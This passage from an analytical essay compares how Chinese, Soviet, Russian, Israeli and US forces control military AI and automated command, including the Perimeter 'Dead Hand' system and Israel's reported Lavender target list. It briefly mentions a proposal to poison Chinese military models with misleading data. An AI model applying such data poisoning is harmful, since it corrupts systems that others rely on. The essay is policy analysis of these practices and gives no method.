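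The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* argued in 2025 that officers who fear contradicting the leadership filter the intelligence they pass on, so AI trained on it may give Xi an inflated idea of his chances against Taiwan. The PLA last fought a major war in 1979 and hopes that simulations and predictive models can make up for its inexperience, which makes this distortion more dangerous.

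Lim looks at readiness reports and the purges, while the institute's article deals mostly with intelligence and simulated war. The article bases its argument on the nature of authoritarian government and the Russian example. Neither the article nor Lim's counts include a Chinese case in which filtered data spoiled a model. The weakness they identify in PLA systems is therefore plausible, but nobody outside China can check how those systems perform.

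### Could sensors replace the reports?

The PLA could collect data automatically instead of asking officers for it. Vehicles can record their own engine hours and fuel, firing ranges can score hits electronically, and satellite positioning can show where each company went during an exercise. Headquarters could feed these records directly to its software. The PLA would probably also welcome such a system because it already wants to monitor its people more closely.

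Automatic records would expose crude lies. A commander could not claim that 30 tanks had taken part in an exercise if only 18 engines had started. Supply and maintenance data would probably improve a good deal, and so would software that plans transport or repairs.

Readiness for battle is harder to measure. If officers script an exercise so that nothing goes wrong, the sensors will accurately record a staged event. A unit can also run its engines just to build up hours, or shoot only on clear days at familiar distances. No sensor shows whether a battalion staff could cope with a surprise, an ability the PLA complains its officers lack. People also decide where to put the sensors, when to switch them on and how to label what they record.

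Sensors can supply false data too. The institute's 2025 article recommends that the United States and its allies feed misleading information to China's models, and Kania mentions poisoning training data as a likely method of attack. A fake radar signal would deceive the software even if the PLA's officers were honest. Sensor data also travels over the network that an enemy would jam, so using it to correct false reports would make the army more dependent on its communications links in wartime. The method would work better before a war, when headquarters could collect the records undisturbed.

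### What mission command avoids

Fear of jamming was one reason American naval planners turned to mission command, as Conners (2021) explains in *Mission Command Is Essential to Mission Success*. In *Decentralized Command and Control in the Littoral Strike Group*, the Taiwanese naval officers 黃 and 趙 (2026) want their fleet to be able to fight on without new instructions if the PLA attacks its headquarters. They treat decentralised command as an option alongside central command, to be used when conditions demand it.

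An officer near his drones is also harder to cut off from them. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. With the same transmitter, a captain 10 kilometres from his drones reaches them with a signal 100 times stronger than he would from 100 kilometres, so a jammer needs 100 times the power to drown it out.

Putting commanders closer to their drones does not remove the problem. Jamming in Ukraine targets the link between small drones and their operators, who are usually near the front, according to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute. For drones that lose this link, an American captain has the same four rules to choose from as a Chinese theatre headquarters. A lieutenant who loses contact with his captain can still work out what the captain would want, but drones the captain sent to guard a bridge can only apply the rules he gave them. Mission command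 might also lead to more unauthorised attacks in a crisis, because more officers are able to launch them.

American commanders are less exposed to false reports in battle, because the officer who decides can often see his own unit. In peacetime, however, US forces also rely on paperwork. Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College found in *Lying to Ourselves* (2015) that Army officers routinely certified training that had not happened, largely because the Army required more training than they had time for. Lim's officers would lie out of fear rather than overload, but the records could mislead software just as badly. The US Army's own college published the study, so its officers could argue openly about the cause, an advantage that has little to do with mission command.

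## Do other armies and other explanations fit better?

If a habit of delegating to people shapes how an army treats machines, the pattern should appear in other countries too. Centralised armies should keep their machines under close control. Armies that practise mission command should either give machines more freedom or give different people the power to override them. The Soviet Union, Russia and Israel allow partial tests.

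### What Perimeter automated

The Soviet Union is the nearest precedent for the PLA because a communist party controlled its armed forces and placed political officers in its units. The match is imperfect because Chinese commissars still share command. Wortzel writes that the Soviet commissar supervised the commander until 1925, but that by the end of the Second World War his successors worked mainly on propaganda and morale.

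Soviet leaders spent heavily on automated command for their nuclear forces. Automating the transmission of orders gave a few men in Moscow more time to decide whether to launch. Varfolomei Korobushin, a general who had been in charge of the control systems of the land-based missiles, explained the timing in a 1992 interview included in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon. Radar would confirm an American attack about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. An order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site, and the missiles needed about a minute to get ready. If the leaders took ten minutes to decide, nearly three minutes would remain.

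Perimeter, which Korobushin called the Dead Hand, was meant for a war in which those men had died before giving the order. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter from a reference book on the Russian arsenal, describes a system that was automatic at the bottom but not at the top:

| Step | Who or what carries it out |
|---|---|
| Authorising retaliation in advance | The supreme commander, early in the conflict |
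| Confirming that he is out of contact and that nuclear weapons have exploded on national territory | Equipment |
| Ordering the launch of the "command rockets" | People at the central command centre or a reserve one |
| Broadcasting the launch order and codes | The command rockets, for 20 to 50 minutes |
| Firing the missiles in their silos | Automatic, with no action by the local crews |

An earlier plan would have automated the order as well. Once a leader had activated Perimeter, it would have fired the command rockets unless someone stopped it within a set time. According to the chapter, planners rejected this partly because they might not be able to stop the algorithm.

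Soviet witnesses disagree about whether the Soviet Union built a system that could launch its rockets automatically. Korobushin said sensors for light, radioactivity and pressure would have fired the rockets without anyone pushing a button, although leaders would switch the system on only in a crisis. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who said he and his subordinates had designed the sensor trigger, told Hines and colleagues that it was never built. He said Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff, had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) adds that another general, Andrian Danilevich, said the Soviets had stopped work on such systems because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several other witnesses sided with Korobushin.

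Later writers also disagree about how automated the Dead Hand is. A RAND paper on how a nuclear war could start by mistake treats it as an automated system that needs no real-time command from national leaders. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation relays a *Wired* article in which the launch decision passes to one man in a bunker. Surikov's account seems more credible than Korobushin's, because a designer has little reason to invent the rejection of his own work. The dates also fit, since Akhromeev became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, and Perimeter came into service in 1985, according to *Wired*, as cited in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*.

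On this reading, a party army refused to let a machine make its most important decision, as we would expect from the argument about China, but the refusal came from a professional soldier. Surikov said that Oleg Baklanov, the Central Committee secretary in charge of military industry, had approved the automatic trigger. Danilevich's reasons, that the trigger was dangerous and unreliable, would have persuaded an American general too. The United States also prepared to fight on after losing its command posts. From the late 1960s, launch officers aboard American aircraft could fire silo missiles if the missiles' own crews were dead.

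The Soviet system also restrained the leader. He could not order a launch until the early-warning network had produced a "missile attack" signal. For a first strike, he and the defence minister would have had to order officers at the General Staff to create the signal by hand. An American president needs no second person to order a launch. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* reports that two Soviet veterans told *Wired* that Perimeter had a similar purpose, since a nervous leader would have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning if retaliation was certain. The designers were worried about rash superiors, which the argument about distrusted subordinates leaves out.

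Soviet purchases are also an unreliable guide to what the party or the army wanted. Burr and Savranskaya report that the defence industry used its influence to build weapons the armed services had not asked for. Surikov worked for an institute in that industry, so his trigger may reflect what engineers could sell as much as commanders' views on control.

### Russia's rehearsed tactics

Russia kept much of the Soviet style of command after the Communist Party lost power. It is therefore a rough example of centralised command without party control, although Wortzel notes that Vladimir Putin has revived political work in the ranks.

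McDermott and Bartles (2020), in *The Russian Military Decision-Making Process & Automated Command and Control*, judge that lower-level Russian commanders have little or no concept of commander's intent. A battalion commander usually chooses from a set of well-rehearsed battle drills and draws his plan on a map. His small staff checks the plan against force ratios, using printed charts that replace much of the calculation. McDermott and Bartles compare this to an American football team with a playbook, which does well with the plays it has practised and badly with any others.

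Software can copy a playbook more easily than judgement, because a standard drill has known inputs and staff already treat checking it as arithmetic. Russia has put automated command systems at the centre of its military reforms since 2008, mainly to issue orders faster than an enemy can. There, centralised command goes together with enthusiasm for automation at headquarters.

But in the same study, McDermott and Bartles write that networked forces need more commanders who can decide quickly and delegate, which they call an unfamiliar challenge for the Russian military. Automation could therefore push a centralised army towards mission command. By 2020, however, the automation programme had suffered repeated delays and only part of the force had the equipment.

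Russia's systems at that time transmitted and checked human orders, so they are weak evidence about weapons that choose their own targets. The study also predates the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which may have changed Russian practice considerably. For the argument about China, Russia mostly shows that an army can distrust its lieutenants' initiative and still be enthusiastic about computers.

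### Israel and the list of 37,000

Israel's army has a mission command tradition, and Talmadge counts it among the armies closest to her war-winning type. It has also used AI to identify people in Gaza as possible targets. Fortune (2024) reported that unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender, which gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. A high score made someone a potential target, and the list reportedly reached 37,000 names. The officers said they knew the system was only 90% accurate but spent just seconds on each name, mostly confirming that it belonged to a man. Fortune could not verify their accounts. According to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, one source put the time at 20 seconds and called the approval a "rubber stamp".

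The army disputes this, saying that analysts must examine each target independently and that the system's output is not a list of operatives whom soldiers may attack. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who describe the AI's suggestions as a very preliminary step. They say legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then study the suggestions in a "target room".

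The reported numbers suggest that the checks were not rushed for lack of staff. At 20 seconds each, one analyst could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the work would take roughly 6,200 hours, or about a month for 20 analysts working ten-hour days. If the system was wrong about one name in ten, the list included some 3,700 people who were not militants, and checking that each person was male would have caught very few of them.

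According to the officers, an army with a mission command tradition exercised very loose control over its AI, as the "more" version of the argument implies. But *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes hurried review to automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and tired analysts, none of which comes from mission command. Pressure for high numbers usually comes from superiors, and PLA officers who already inflate their training results would be at least as likely to give in to it.

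By the army's account, lawyers and senior officers check what the machine proposes. This is tight control through layers of approval, which has little to do with leaving decisions to subordinates. The Israeli case therefore supports opposite conclusions depending on which account is right, and outsiders cannot settle that. Both accounts could also be partly true, if officers carefully reviewed targets that were senior commanders or buildings but hardly reviewed ordinary fighters at all.

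### Why so few cases prove little

A missile system from the 1980s, Russian staff software and a list of suspects in Gaza differ in far more than command culture. The missile system concerned the survival of a country, while the list helped an army at war choose individual people to attack. Any of these differences could explain how much control each army kept.

Even if all three cases fit the argument, that would not prove much. If command culture had no effect and each case had an even chance of fitting anyway, all three would fit by luck one time in eight. In fact, the Soviet case fits only in part, the Russian case suggests enthusiasm for automation, and whether the Israeli case fits depends on which account one believes.

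The cases also leave out some combinations of government and command style. Dictatorship and centralised command do not always go together. Hitler's army inherited mission command, though Wortzel writes that Hitler apparently resented it as a limit on his own control. Separating the effects of government and command style would require AI-era examples of a dictatorship that delegates and a democracy that does not.

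Comparing two armies that use the same weapon would help more. In the 1990s China bought the Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then attacks without further orders. The PLA was evidently willing to accept that degree of autonomy. But radars are easy to recognise, and China bought the Harpy long before Xi took power, so the purchase doesn't show how the PLA would treat a drone that hunts for soldiers.

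### Six other reasons for caution

An army might be careful with AI for reasons unrelated to how it treats its officers. Each reason in the table leads to at least one prediction that differs from those of the command-culture argument.

| Reason for caution | What to expect if it is right | What to expect if command culture is right |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable technology | Caution fades as systems pass better tests | Caution continues even when the system works |
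| Lack of combat data | Most caution where records are scarce, as in a large joint landing | Most caution where someone could gain power from misuse |
| Enemy tampering | Closed, hardened systems, and sometimes no remote switch | A remote switch at a trusted headquarters |
| Nuclear risk | Both countries strict about nuclear weapons and more relaxed elsewhere | China stricter about conventional weapons too |
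| Law | Strict rules where civilians may die | Strict rules even over empty sea |
| Diplomatic image | Strict language abroad, few demands at home | Strict internal rules, whatever foreigners hear |

Unreliable technology explains most of what Chinese specialists write. Bresnick found that they distrusted AI itself and also doubted whether the PLA's technical standards and testing were good enough. Unreliability explains less of what *PLA Daily* publishes. AI improved greatly between 2018 and 2025. If poor performance were the only reason for caution, the share of the newspaper's AI articles affirming the commander's authority should have fallen, but it rose slightly. This may be partly because better AI can be considered for more important jobs, which gives officers new worries.

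Combat data matter most for the comparison because a shortage of them could make China more cautious than the United States even without the party's influence. American forces have decades of recent operations to learn from, whereas the PLA has no recent war. Bresnick lists the collection, management and analysis of military data among the problems that may be especially relevant to the PLA. Israel also fits this explanation, since it had plenty of data from years of watching Gaza closely and reportedly relied heavily on Lavender. The PLA's requests for decision-support software are mild evidence against the explanation, because good data are scarcest for command decisions.

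This explanation is also hard to separate from party control. If officers falsify reports because they fear the party, as Lim suspects, the party is part of the reason the data are bad. If the PLA distrusted its AI because it lacked honest data, its caution would come partly from its political system, but not from fear of losing command of the machines.

A remote override lets a distant headquarters stop a drone, but an enemy who steals the codes could use it too. An army that worried mainly about hackers might therefore omit the override from some weapons and rely on limits set before launch, while a leader who worried mainly about his own officers would want it. The PLA tenders that researchers have described so far mention encryption but no override, which fits a fear of foreign enemies better than a fear of insiders.

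Nuclear risk explains the Soviet decision about Perimeter well. It also explains the one clear agreement between Washington and Beijing on military AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, even though their countries have very different command cultures. But fear of nuclear war doesn't explain why *PLA Daily* insists on the commander's authority over ordinary drones.

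Law seems to influence the United States more visibly than China. Directive 3000.09 exempts some operator-supervised defences against missiles from senior review, and a ship shooting down a missile is unlikely to kill civilians. Legal caution could explain that exemption, but so could the need for speed. Chinese legal scholars debate human control, but without a published rule like the American one, it is hard to know whether any commander has to follow their arguments.

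Concern for diplomatic image would explain why the foreign ministry's demands are stricter than anything in the PLA's known purchases, and why the English version of a spokesman's answer included a promise missing from the Chinese version. But it cannot explain eight years of articles in a Chinese newspaper for Chinese soldiers.

On most of these points, the evidence favours a rival explanation over command culture. Command culture is most successful at explaining the newspaper's message, which had a domestic audience and stayed the same as the technology improved. But officers protecting their own role would explain that message at least as well.

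### Two cities, one drone

None of the six rival explanations gives the PLA a reason to treat two equally unreliable machines differently because one is closer to the leadership, a weakness that a researcher could use.

Suppose the PLA gave the same armed patrol drone to garrisons in Beijing and Chongqing, a very large city in the southwest. The software, error rate and training data would be identical, hackers could attack either garrison, and a mistake would endanger about as many civilians. Fear of bad technology, bad data, tampering or lawsuits would lead to the same rules in both cities. A party that feared its own officers would want stricter rules in Beijing, where a plotter could use the drones against the leaders. It might require the political officer's approval before each flight, or keep control of the drones' on/off switch at the CMC.

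Every government guards its capital, so the difference between the PLA's rules in Beijing and in other Chinese cities would need to be compared with the same difference in the United States. In a hypothetical case, the PLA requires four approvals in Beijing and one in Chongqing, while US forces require two in Washington and one in Chicago. The difference is three approvals in China and one in the United States, and party control might explain the extra two. The real rules for the Beijing garrison are probably secret.

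The comparison would also show who holds the override. If the extra approvals in Beijing all came from engineers, the party's fear of its officers would be a poor explanation. If they came from commissars, or if only the CMC could release the drones, the rival explanations would be less convincing. Such a difference may be most likely to become public through procurement, for instance in a request for patrol robots that required a second key only in the capital.
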